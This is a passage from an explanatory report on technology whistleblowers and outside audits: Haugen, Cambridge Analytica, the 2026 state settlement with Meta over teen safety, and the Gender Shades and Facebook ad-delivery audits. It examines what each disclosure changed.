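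A year after going public, Haugen said that much had not changed at Meta and pointed instead to new European laws, according to Axios' *Facebook whistleblower is still pushing for change*. In *The Facebook Files, One year later*, Halgand-Mishra and Shultz also wrote that she had made a difference in legislation, as well as in judicial inquiries and continued pressure on the industry, though both are advocates for whistleblowers. She testified while Britain was drafting its Online Safety Bill and the European Union was negotiating its Digital Services Act, and the chairman of the British committee credited the Journal's reporting for some of the committee's recommendations. But both bills predated her disclosures. Haugen has also said she is proud to have brought about the EU's whistleblower directive, which the EU adopted in 2019, before her disclosures.

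### Cambridge Analytica and the order that followed

Facebook had behaved differently three years earlier. In March 2018 The Observer and the New York Times published the account of Christopher Wylie, who had worked for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy and, loosely speaking, a Facebook customer, rather than for Facebook itself. He supplied documents as well as testimony, and later gave evidence to the British Parliament and the US Senate.

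Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic, built a personality quiz that a few hundred thousand Facebook users installed. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about users' friends, so the quiz could gather data on up to 87 million people, by Facebook's estimate. Nearly all of them had never seen the quiz. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica for use in targeting voters.

Facebook first threatened to sue over the reporting. Indicator's *Why this Facebook scandal is different* recounts that Zuckerberg then told Congress, "It was my mistake, and I'm sorry," and that the company investigated other apps and shut off some partners' access to data. Facebook also reduced the data that apps received when someone logged in with a Facebook account, and closed or narrowed several interfaces that developers had used to collect data about events, groups and pages. Most of these product changes came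 within a month.

#### What Facebook had already restricted

Facebook announced the most important restriction before the leak, in April 2014, when it said apps would lose general access to the data of users' friends. It gave existing apps a year to adapt. By the time Wylie spoke, a new quiz could not have collected friends' data as Kogan's had. The Guardian had also reported in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica was using data taken from Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook responded by banning the app and asking those involved to certify that they had deleted the data, but it did not tell the people affected.

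The 2014 restriction had exceptions, though. The FTC alleged in its July 2019 case that Facebook had kept sharing friends' data with some developers until at least June 2018. If so, the leak may well have ended the last exceptions, although it did not prompt the original restriction. It also led Facebook to narrow the login data apps received and to investigate old apps, neither of which it had announced before the leak.

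The case ended in a $5 billion penalty, equal to about 9% of Facebook's revenue for 2018, and a 20-year order that a federal court approved in 2020. The order requires a privacy committee on Facebook's board, regular outside assessments, and compliance certificates signed personally by Zuckerberg. It mostly covers how Facebook oversees its use of data, and still allows the company to collect a great deal of it.

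The FTC could impose all this because Facebook was already under a 2012 order not to deceive users about their privacy. Wylie's disclosure gave the agency reason to investigate whether Facebook had broken that order. Haugen's most famous documents concerned teenagers' mental health, which no comparable order covered. Responding to her disclosure would also have put more of Facebook's business at risk. The company could cut off outside developers and still use the data itself, but a less engaging feed threatened the core of its advertising business.

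### Zhang, Zatko and Béjar

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at Facebook, found in 2018 that an administrator of the Honduran president's page was running hundreds of other pages made to look like ordinary people and using them to applaud the president's posts. Facebook removed the network nearly a year after she first reported it. She found a similar operation in Azerbaijan that harassed the opposition. Facebook removed that one in October 2020, more than a year after she reported it but less than a month after BuzzFeed News published parts of her farewell memo to colleagues.

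Zhang later gave internal documents to The Guardian and testified to a British parliamentary committee. One of Haugen's complaints used the same evidence, citing a former data scientist's account of governments' "blatant" attempts to abuse the platform, according to Just Security's *SEC Complaints*. The timing of the Azerbaijan case suggests that publicity led Facebook to act where internal reports had not. But Facebook removed individual networks without stopping one person from running many pages. Opposition politicians in small countries had the most reason to demand more, but they had no power over Facebook.

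Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, was Twitter's head of security until the company dismissed him in January 2022. That July he sent a long complaint with supporting documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the FTC and the Department of Justice, and in September he testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee. He alleged that around half the staff had access to sensitive live systems, and that Twitter had never complied with a 2011 FTC order to protect users' data. Twitter said his account was inaccurate. The FTC had already obtained a $150 million penalty and a stricter order in May over a separate breach, so Zatko can't have caused either. Elon Musk made the most immediate use of Zatko's evidence, adding it to his case for getting out of buying Twitter. Musk bought the company in October and dismissed much of its staff, so it is unclear which later changes to its security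 were due to Zatko.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, returned to advise Instagram from 2019 to 2021. He helped design a survey that asked users about their recent bad experiences instead of counting posts that broke the rules. One in eight users under 16 reported unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous seven days. Béjar emailed the results to Zuckerberg and other executives on 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified to the Senate. He testified to a Senate subcommittee himself in November 2023.

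Meta changed more after Béjar's testimony. In January 2024 it tightened the default settings on who could message teenagers, and that September it announced Teen Accounts. According to the company's description, as summarised in Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), all teenagers are enrolled automatically, and the accounts are private by default and have the strictest message settings. The 2021 tools had lacked these defaults. But dozens of states had sued Meta two weeks before Béjar testified, and Congress was considering a children's safety bill, so no one knows how much his testimony contributed to the changes.

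Whether the settings work is disputed. In 2025 Béjar, the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy and several charities used test accounts to check 47 of Instagram's 53 listed safety tools for teenagers. They judged about 64% of the tools to be missing, ineffective or very easy to get round, according to WORLD's *Instagram unsafe for teens by design, report says*. Meta disputed the report. In a much smaller trial of Teen Accounts, four of five young testers logged distressing experiences with recommended content, the Star Tribune reported. Neither test shows whether fewer teenagers now receive sexual advances, which Meta could show by repeating Béjar's survey in the same form and publishing the result.

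### How a tip to the SEC works

Haugen and Zatko both complained to the SEC, which regulates what companies tell investors but has no authority over app safety. They had few better choices. When British legislators asked Haugen whom she would have told about a danger, she said a bus driver in the United States would have a public safety number to call, but she had known of nothing similar at Facebook (UK Parliament, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021).

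The SEC has a working system for insiders, which Congress created in 2010 after the financial crisis. A whistleblower submits original information about a possible breach of securities law, normally on a form called a TCR, for "tip, complaint or referral", and can remain anonymous by filing through a lawyer. Not submitting the form can count against a claimant. The SEC (2025) refused an award to one group mainly because staff had not used their information, but it also noted that they had never submitted a TCR. Staff review the tip and decide whether to investigate, usually without telling the public. They may pass it to the Department of Justice, other agencies or state attorneys general. If the tip leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money. By 2020, tips had led to $2.7 billion in penalties and about $500 million in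 awards, according to Just Security.

To use this system, an insider has to argue that the company misled investors about a danger to users. In her complaint about children, Haugen contrasted Zuckerberg's testimony that he did not believe the platform harmed children with the internal research. She argued that the difference was "material", meaning important to a reasonable investor, because parents and teenagers who knew the truth might leave and reduce advertising revenue, some shareholders would refuse to invest on ethical grounds, and regulators might step in. Haugen filed eight such complaints in 2021, on subjects from human trafficking to inflated user numbers, and two more in February 2022 on misinformation about climate change and Covid-19, as Gizmodo reported.

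The approach has worked once against Facebook. In 2019, on the day of its FTC settlement, the company agreed to pay the SEC $100 million for telling investors that users' data might be misused, when it had known since 2015 that some had been. But the SEC punishes the false statement rather than the harm, so a company can comply by describing the danger accurately in its annual report or by saying less about safety in public.

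The SEC announced no case based on Haugen's complaints within the first year. Hers were not the first complaints it had received about Facebook. *Pressure on SEC to Investigate Facebook Mounts Following New Whistleblower Allegations*, in Whistleblower Network News, reports that a law firm said it had filed numerous SEC complaints about the company since 2017, all for anonymous clients. The SEC has since retreated from a related kind of case. In November 2025 it dropped what remained of a lawsuit accusing the software company SolarWinds of fraud over a security statement on its website, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for Q4 2025* expects the agency to be more cautious about cybersecurity cases in which the false statement was not in a filing or similar communication aimed at investors.

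#### Attaullah Baig and WhatsApp

Baig, a former head of security at Meta's messaging service WhatsApp, also presented his concerns as legal violations, without success. He alleged that far too many employees had access to users' data, in breach of the FTC order that followed Cambridge Analytica. By Baig's account, a senior engineer had told him, "This company doesn't do anything for security unless forced by the FTC." He wrote to Zuckerberg twice and sent a tip to the SEC in November 2024, according to Frank on Fraud (2025). Meta dismissed him in February 2025, less than a month after he complained to the federal agency that handles retaliation claims. Meta said his work had been poor.

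Baig sued in September 2025 under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of public companies who report securities violations or certain kinds of fraud. A judge dismissed the suit after a hearing in March 2026 because Baig had not plausibly shown that he had reported such violations or fraud, according to Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed*. The ruling means that the act may not protect an insider who reports a privacy problem without presenting it as fraud or a securities violation. The judge did not decide whether WhatsApp was secure.

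Invezz's *US agency shuts probe into WhatsApp encryption claims against Meta* (2026) describes an SEC complaint, also from November 2024, that reportedly led another agency to investigate WhatsApp. The complaint may or may not have been Baig's. An investigator at the second agency wrote in an email that contractors and overseas staff had varying access to message content since at least 2019. Two people who had moderated content under a Meta contract said they had broad access. Meta maintains that nobody outside a chat can read it, and the agency closed the investigation. No change to WhatsApp has been publicly linked to either complaint.

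### Do documents matter more than testimony?

A common lesson from Haugen is that insiders should bring documents, because a company can dismiss a former employee as disgruntled but can't easily disown its own slides. Her case supports this, since she had never worked on Instagram and her word alone about its effect on teenagers would have carried little weight. Facebook disputed what the research meant but had to accept that it existed, and published some of it. Baig's case partly supports the lesson too. Much of what reached the public was his account of conversations, but his lawsuit failed on a point of law, not for lack of documents.

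The other cases fit badly. Zhang, Zatko and Béjar all had documents. The contractor who told The Guardian about Siri gave an account without published documents, and Apple suspended the programme within a week. The Guardian's 2015 report on Cambridge Analytica also drew on documents and led to little, but much the same facts caused a crisis in 2018, when they came from Wylie, who was named and willing to appear on camera. Donald Trump had been elected in between, which may explain more of the difference than Wylie does. In this small group of cases, the presence of a rule or an impatient customer predicts what the company did at least as well as the kind of evidence does.

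Documents seem to have a clearer advantage later, in court, where cases drawing on Meta's internal research reached judgment in 2026. Even there, someone still has to explain them. Investors sued Meta after the Journal's series, and Goodwin's *Northern District of California Partially Dismisses Investor Suit Against Meta* (2025) describes a federal judge's September 2024 ruling on which claims could proceed. The judge let the investors rely on the allegation that Meta had extensive research on Instagram's harm to teenagers, but rejected selected quotations from other internal documents because the investors could not identify who had written, received or reviewed them. The investors also had to give some reason to think that executives knew what was in a report, not just that they had access to it.

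Haugen's evidence in London illustrates what a witness can add. Most people understood Facebook to have said that it removed 97% of hate speech, while internal estimates put the share at 3% to 5%. Haugen told the committee that both figures could be true. To get 97%, Facebook divided the posts its software had caught by all the posts it had removed, not by all the hate speech on the site. If there were 1,000 hateful posts, and the company removed 39 that its software found and one that a user reported, it could announce a rate of 97.5% with 960 of the posts still up.

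## Court cases built on internal documents

In the year after Frances Haugen's leak, Meta kept engagement at the centre of its feeds, and the SEC announced no case against it. Court cases took longer but achieved much more. On 26 August 2026, almost five years after the Wall Street Journal's article on Instagram and teenage girls, a federal judge entered a consent judgment that limits how long American teenagers can spend on Instagram and Facebook each day. Meta also agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion.

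### From the leak to a lawsuit

State attorneys general enforce consumer protection laws, which generally forbid companies from deceiving the public. Many had already objected to Instagram Kids. In November 2021, two months after the Journal's article, a bipartisan group announced a joint investigation into how Meta promoted Instagram to children and teenagers. The group cited the reports about Meta's own research.

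The two senators who had requested that research in August had to rely on the company's goodwill, but state law usually lets attorneys general demand documents before they decide whether to sue.

The investigation took almost two years. In October 2023, 33 attorneys general sued Meta together in federal court, and nine more sued in their own states, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The states alleged that Meta collected data from children under 13, made design decisions that drove excessive use, and lied to the public about how safe its products were, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

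The states had blacked out many details of what executives allegedly knew. A fuller, 233-page version of the complaint became public that November. It alleged that Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of children under 13 on Instagram between early 2019 and mid-2023, according to techyes' *The states suing Meta over youth mental health reveal more* (2023).

### What lawyers can get that a leaker can't

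Haugen's documents end in May 2021, when she left Facebook. Litigation produced later records, including the count of under-13 reports, which covers two more years, and an email Zuckerberg wrote after her leak, in response to it, about whether to change the company's approach to research.

Lawyers can also ask for particular people's messages, whereas a leaker can only share what they can open at work. Emails handed over in discovery normally include the sender, recipients and date, which Meta's investors lacked for some of their quotations. Lawyers can then question the senders and recipients under oath.

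In September 2026 a jury in a second New Mexico case, over Cambridge Analytica, found that Meta had lied wilfully on 26 occasions about privacy, hate speech, misinformation and its investigation of outside apps, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the jury counted 43 million violations of state law, which would have meant a penalty of $220 billion. In October Judge Francis Mathew reduced the penalty to $25 billion, or about $580 a violation.

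Mathew justified a penalty of that size partly by citing "the evidence concerning Facebook's internal knowledge and practices". He found that Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, had overseen materials, known internally as a "song sheet", that coordinated the company's public answers. Employees had already concluded that Facebook could not keep some of the promises it was making.

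The ruling also suggests that Facebook's 2018 investigation of other apps was closer to a statement than to action. Mathew found that the company knew it could not carry out the comprehensive investigation it had promised, largely because it had kept poor records and had not vetted developers. He called the investigation "willfully ineffective". Christopher Wylie could not have disclosed this in March 2018, because Facebook had not yet made the promise.

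The public sees documents from discovery only if a court unseals them or a lawyer uses them at trial, and a settlement can prevent both. In May 2026 Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok settled a federal test case. Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group, attributed this to the "troves of evidence" against them. That may be right, but companies also settle to avoid legal costs and unpredictable juries, so a settlement reveals little about the unseen documents.

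### New Mexico and Los Angeles

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, brought a separate child safety case against Meta in December 2023, focused on sexual exploitation. State investigators had set up accounts under the names of invented children and recorded the sexual material and messages from adults that the accounts received. This was closer to an external audit than a leak, although the state could demand Meta's documents once it sued.

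On 24 March 2026, after one day of deliberation, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act. TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* reports a penalty of $375 million, based on the maximum of $5,000 per violation. That works out to 75,000 violations.

The verdict cost Meta money, but the changes to its products came from a judge, who had to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or safety of a whole community. On 6 August the judge ruled that Meta had contributed to a youth mental health crisis in the state and ordered it to pay $567 million for treatment and prevention, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). Sinkewicz's *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (2026) reports that the order also requires safety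 measures for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram over five years. Torrez called the judgment "historic" but complained that decades-old laws still limited what the state could do to protect children online, according to Raw Story's *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026).

On 25 March, a day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said that using Instagram and YouTube from childhood had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial. The award is trivial for Meta and Google, but thousands of individuals and school districts have brought similar cases, and 1,000 awards of that size would total $6 billion.

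Meta said it would appeal against the March verdict in New Mexico, and it plans to appeal against the $25 billion judgment too. Meta and Google also disputed the Los Angeles verdict. Higher courts could still reduce or overturn these awards. The multistate judgment is more secure, because a company can't normally appeal against an order it has agreed to.

### Eight days of trial

The multistate trial opened in Oakland on 18 August. Calvert (2026) writes in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that it covered only California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, as a test for the other states. Arturo Béjar, the former Facebook engineering director, testified first. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, began testifying on 25 August and defended the company's record.

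Meta settled the next day. State AGs and Meta asked the court to adopt their negotiated terms in their *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered judgment that day for 27 attorneys general, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026). Other states in the deal needed their own judgments. Altogether, 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories joined. Some reports put the total at $18 billion because they include Texas's separate agreement. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) treats the two deals together.

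The New Mexico verdict suggests why Meta might have wanted to settle. The state has about 2.1 million people, so the jury's penalty was about $175 per resident. The jurisdictions in the multistate deal have about 285 million people, and the same rate would have cost Meta about $50 billion, nearly three times what it agreed to pay. This is only a rough indication of the risk, because states have different laws and might have proved fewer violations. But Meta had lost before two juries and one judge in five months, and Zuckerberg had yet to testify.

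### What Meta agreed to

Until August, Meta could reverse most of its protections for teenagers whenever it liked. The settlement makes them legally binding (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). Most of the protections last ten years, and they apply only in the United States (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, 2026).

Several of the terms tighten features Instagram already had. Some of the earlier versions came with Teen Accounts in 2024.

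| Feature | Instagram before the judgment | Under-18s under the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | A reminder to leave after 60 minutes | A two-hour limit across both apps, unless a parent lifts it |
| Night | Muted notifications, 10pm to 7am | No access from midnight to 6am, unless a parent allows it |
| Like counts | Users could choose to hide them | Always hidden |
| Feed | Optional chronological feeds | An optional feed that is not personalised |

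The time limit and the night block are the biggest changes. Parents can remove the time limit, although some reports called it a "hard cap". It is still much stronger than Instagram's opt-in parental supervision, because it applies even if the parent does nothing.

Less evidence supports the rule on like counts. The attorneys general have required a change that, judging by Meta's own Project Daisy test, may do little, though the test did not rule out a benefit for some teenagers.

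California Attorney General lists several other requirements:

- Meta must block notifications to teenagers from 10pm to 7am, and from 8am to 3pm during the school year.
- It must respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content.
- It must ban image filters that imitate cosmetic procedures for users under 18.
- It must not make false or misleading statements about its safety features.

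The rules for teenagers all depend on Meta knowing which users are teenagers. The company already used AI to look for users who had lied about their age, but this did not always work. Meta must now improve its checks, use outside tools as well as its own, and meet targets for how often it mistakes a minor for an adult. If it removes a child under 13, it must also check the ages of that child's friends.

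#### An auditor, and someone to tell

An independent auditor will monitor Meta for five years, with broad access to the company's information and the right to take concerns to the attorneys general. The judgment protects staff who speak to the auditor. A Meta employee worried about teenagers will be able to tell someone outside the company without having to present the problem as a fraud on investors, as Haugen had to.

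Meta must also continue its internal research on users. Without this duty, Meta would have had a strong reason to do less research, since its own findings had been used against it in these cases. The research could also help show whether the harm falls. Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* reports that the auditor will evaluate whether Meta has introduced the safety features and how effective they are. This evaluation could produce a measured outcome, which hardly any other case has done, but harm will need to be measured the same way before and after the changes.

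#### The clauses about TikTok and YouTube

Some of the strictest terms will take effect only if competitors accept similar ones. If they do, the daily limit would fall from two hours to one, and the night block would run from 10pm to 7am. About 30% of the money, or $5.3 billion according to Canadian Lawyer, also depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting the same measures and making a similar payout.

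Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who face restrictions on one app "simply move to another". The company has an obvious interest in restricting its competitors, but the argument is reasonable, given where Pornhub's viewers seem to have gone. The clauses give the states a reason to pursue TikTok and YouTube, since success would bring in more money from Meta as well as from those companies. They also make the strongest protections for Instagram's teenagers depend on TikTok and Google, which are not part of the deal. Neither company answered the Associated Press's requests for comment in August.

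About $12 billion of the $17.1 billion is guaranteed over ten years. That averages $1.2 billion a year, or a little over two days of Meta's 2025 revenue. The product changes may cost Meta more if teenagers see fewer advertisements or lose the habit of using the apps.

### What had changed by December 2026

The first instalment was due by 26 September and the next is due on 15 January 2027, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. A state receives nothing until a court has entered its own judgment. The deal lists ways states may spend the money, such as expanding the 988 suicide and crisis line, but does not require any of these uses.

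On 2 December, 98 days after the judgment, Instagram began letting American teenagers opt out of its recommendation algorithm. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*, describes this as the first part of the settlement to take effect. The daily limit and the night block were still to come. California's attorney general had promised changes "within months", so the changes were not necessarily late.

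Feed ranking was also Haugen's main concern, but teenagers have to opt in to the new feed, as they did with the chronological feeds of 2022. There is little reason to expect many more of them to switch this time unless the app makes the option prominent.

### Would the states have sued without the leak?

The leak very probably caused the joint investigation. The investigation began within two months, and the attorneys general cited the reports about Meta's research when they announced it. It led to the lawsuit that the judgment settled. It is harder to know whether the states would have reached a similar result without the leak.

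New Mexico's child safety case suggests that states might have sued Meta without Haugen's leak. Its investigators used test accounts, which anyone with a phone could have created without her documents. To show that Meta had deceived people, the state also had to show what the company knew, but it could request internal documents after suing. The comparison is limited because Attorney General Raúl Torrez sued two years after the leak and two months after the other states. By then, Meta's knowledge of harm to teenagers was a familiar accusation, and a court was more likely to take such a case seriously.

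The Los Angeles jury held YouTube liable along with Meta, although YouTube had suffered no leak like Haugen's. Evidence from discovery and a plaintiff's own experience can therefore be enough without a leak. But the wave of lawsuits against social media companies grew after Haugen's leak, and lawyers who had read Meta's research had good reason to look for similar documents at other companies, so the leak may have contributed to the verdict against YouTube as well.

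Without the leak, some states would probably still have sued, but later, with narrower claims and fewer states joining. The attorneys general learned from the leak that the research existed and roughly what it contained, so they knew what to ask for. They could then build their case on documents Meta had to give them. The leak could not have produced the judgment alone. Unlike the SEC, the attorneys general also had laws that fitted the accusation, with a penalty for every violation.

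It is easier to show that the lawsuit caused the new limits. In August 2026 Meta was still urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt comparable measures, so an industry-wide trend does not explain why it introduced a two-hour limit. Meta presents the agreement as building on its "longstanding efforts" and admitted no wrongdoing. Teen Accounts predate the settlement by almost two years, but Meta launched them 11 months after the states sued, so they are poor evidence of what it would have done without a lawsuit.

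### Objections to the deal

Holly Grosshans, a lawyer at the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the settlement "not perfect" but said it included many of the protections the group had sought. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) also quotes more critical reactions.

One criticism is that the deal limits teenagers' time on the apps without changing what the apps are designed to do. Meta still earns money by collecting people's data and selling their attention to advertisers. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) calls for more action on the "abusive underlying data practices". Béjar told the Associated Press that the agreement lets Meta define harm, and compared the daily limit to allowing children two hours of alcohol or cigarettes. The comparison assumes that Instagram is harmful in any amount,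 which Meta's self-report surveys can't establish. His point about definitions is stronger, because if Meta decides what counts as harmful content, it could answer 90% of reports on time and still reject most of them.

Free-speech critics object that the states obtained through negotiation what the First Amendment would have prevented them from imposing. Some observers think several terms would not have survived if a legislature or court had ordered them. A night block stops a 17-year-old from reading the news or messaging a friend as well as from scrolling, and an age check can wrongly restrict an adult. Meta agreed to these terms, but its teenage users had no part in the negotiations. The company has also made a speech argument in New Mexico, where its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the $25 billion case an attempt "to impose a tax on speech". The ruling in that case concerned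 Facebook's statements about itself, however, and consumer protection law has long allowed states to punish businesses for false claims.

Enforcement may be the most practical difficulty. TechRadar's *Meta settles its alleged social media harm case for $18B* warns that the changes "may be almost impossible to enforce". A teenager who passes as an adult avoids every limit, and one who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. Meta's record is also discouraging if the 2025 test of Instagram's safety tools by Béjar and others is right, though Meta disputed it.

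A judge can now punish Meta if it breaks its promises. For the first five years, an auditor with inside access can check whether it is keeping them, so outsiders will not have to rely on test accounts or another leak. Most of the restrictions then continue for another five years without the auditor.

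## Outside audits of products

The auditor that will monitor Meta under the August 2026 judgment can demand information from inside the company. Most people who audit technology products have only the access that any customer has, and companies are free to ignore what they find. Some of their audits have still changed products. Gender Shades, a 2018 test of face-analysis software, is one of the few disclosures of any kind whose outcome has been measured.

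### How an audit works

An auditor first needs a question that a test can answer, such as whether a product makes more mistakes with women's faces than with men's. The auditor runs inputs with known right answers through the product and compares the error rates. When there is no right answer, as with the choice of who sees an advertisement, the auditor can run two inputs that differ in one respect and compare the results. Both are "black-box" methods, because the auditor sees what goes into the product and what comes out, but not the model or data in between.

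Auditors can examine a product without the company's cooperation. They can pay for it as developers or advertisers do, set up test accounts, as New Mexico's investigators did on Meta's apps, or use data that volunteers share from their own browsers. If a public body uses the software, auditors may be able to get records through freedom-of-information laws. But companies can obstruct most of these methods. Their terms of service often forbid fake accounts and automated collection, and some platforms have blocked researchers. Auditors in the United States also risk breaking computer-crime law.

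### Gender Shades

In 2017 IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, all sold software that classified people in photographs as men or women. Researchers often tested such software on photo collections of mostly light-skinned people, which can hide a serious fault. If darker-skinned women make up 5% of a collection, software that misclassifies a third of them and no one else is still more than 98% accurate.

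In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two existing collections of face photographs. They built a more balanced collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. Women made up 44.6% of it, and darker-skinned people, as classified on a dermatologist-approved scale, made up 46.4%. They then sent the photographs to the three companies' software through the interface paying developers used. Error rates were highest for darker-skinned women, at up to 34.7%, while the highest rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%.

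The disclosure followed a procedure from computer security, in which researchers privately warn a company about a flaw and give it time to respond before they publish. On 19 December 2017 the three companies received the paper with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the results with the names on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference two weeks later. Naming three rivals at once let each company's customers compare it with its competitors.

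The audit was not entirely external, because Gebru worked at Microsoft Research and Microsoft was one of the companies tested. However, Microsoft's software went through the same test as the others.

#### What the companies fixed

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs. All three companies had released new versions, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The follow-up also tested products from Amazon and the smaller face-recognition company Kairos, neither of which Gender Shades had covered. The table shows each product's error gap, which is the difference in percentage points between its error rates for the groups it served worst and best.

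| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.37 |

Microsoft's software made no mistakes with lighter-skinned men in either test, so its gap equals its error rate for darker-skinned women, which fell from about 20.8% in 2017 to 1.5% in 2018. None of the three companies narrowed its gap by doing worse with men, and their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points.

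IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice in December, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. Counting from the day the public learned of the problem, IBM took 14 days and the other two about four and a half months. The advance notice therefore seems to have mattered, at least for IBM, which had seven weeks to work on the problem before the newspaper article.

#### How much of this was the audit?

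Gender Shades probably had a lot to do with the updates IBM and Microsoft made to their software. Both companies mentioned it when they announced the updates, although neither had an obvious reason to credit a critic. The researchers had not given anyone the photographs between the two tests, so the companies couldn't have trained their software on them.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos supports the same conclusion. In August 2018 they misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women, close to where the named companies had started. But the two make an imperfect control group. Nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse position. The researchers also chose them deliberately, Amazon after learning that police were using its software and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with Gender Shades. If Kairos was already improving its product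 in response to the audit, the comparison understates the audit's effect.

The improvement was also narrow. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the benchmark, counting only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. The follow-up measured 16.97%. Guessing someone's gender is also a different task from identifying them, where an error can lead to a wrongful arrest. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

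To get more varied training data for the fix, IBM collected photographs of faces from Flickr, whose users had not agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset.

#### The 2020 withdrawals

In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until the United States had a federal law governing the technology. The main cause was very likely the nationwide protests against racism in policing. The three companies acted within days of each other, more than two years after the original audit, Gender Shades, which had not named Amazon.

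The audit still contributed. Civil rights groups had cited it in letters about police use of face recognition, and so had shareholders who wanted Amazon to stop selling the technology to police. Their objection was partly about surveillance, which a more accurate product does not prevent and may make worse. Microsoft withdrew even though it had almost eliminated its error gap by 2018.

IBM and Microsoft, the two American companies audited, have largely dropped the feature that was tested, gender classification. IBM shut down its interface in 2020, and Microsoft said in 2022 that it would retire the feature.

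### Facebook's housing advertisements

No law required face-analysis software to work equally well for everyone, but the Fair Housing Act has prohibited racial discrimination in American housing advertisements since 1968. Facebook still took more than six years to deal with the less visible part of the discrimination in its housing ads.

In October 2016 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, bought a Facebook advertisement aimed at house hunters. Its reporters excluded users whom Facebook had classed as having an "affinity" with Black, Asian American or Hispanic people, and Facebook approved the advertisement within 15 minutes. Advertisers selected these exclusions from drop-down menus. They could also exclude a neighbourhood by drawing a red line around it on a map, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. American lenders once used similar maps to refuse mortgages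 in Black neighbourhoods.

Two weeks later Facebook promised to stop advertisers from using these ethnic categories for housing, jobs and credit. ProPublica tried again in November 2017 with dozens of rental advertisements that excluded groups such as Black people, Jews and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved all of them, then apologised and blamed a failure of enforcement.

Lawsuits achieved more. In March 2019 Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups. Later that year it began enforcing rules that barred advertisers in the United States from targeting housing, job or credit ads by age, gender, ZIP code or "multicultural affinity", as Search Engine Journal reported.

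#### When the platform chooses the audience

The settlement restricted what advertisers could choose but left Facebook's own choices alone. Each time Facebook has space for an advertisement, it holds an instant auction among those aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

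The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely a user is to click or take another action the advertiser wants. If the software predicts that women are twice as likely as men to click, the advertisement will win more auctions for women, even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone equally.

Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues tested this in 2019. They bought sets of advertisements with the same budget and target audience and changed only the content. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026), which reviews earlier audits, notes that the bodybuilding advertisements went to an audience that was more than 80% male. In the original experiments, advertisements for lumber jobs went mostly to white men and those for supermarket cashiers mostly to women. The skew remained when the researchers made some images almost transparent, so that people saw a blank but software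 could still read the picture. Users couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's automatic image analysis must have caused at least part of the skew.

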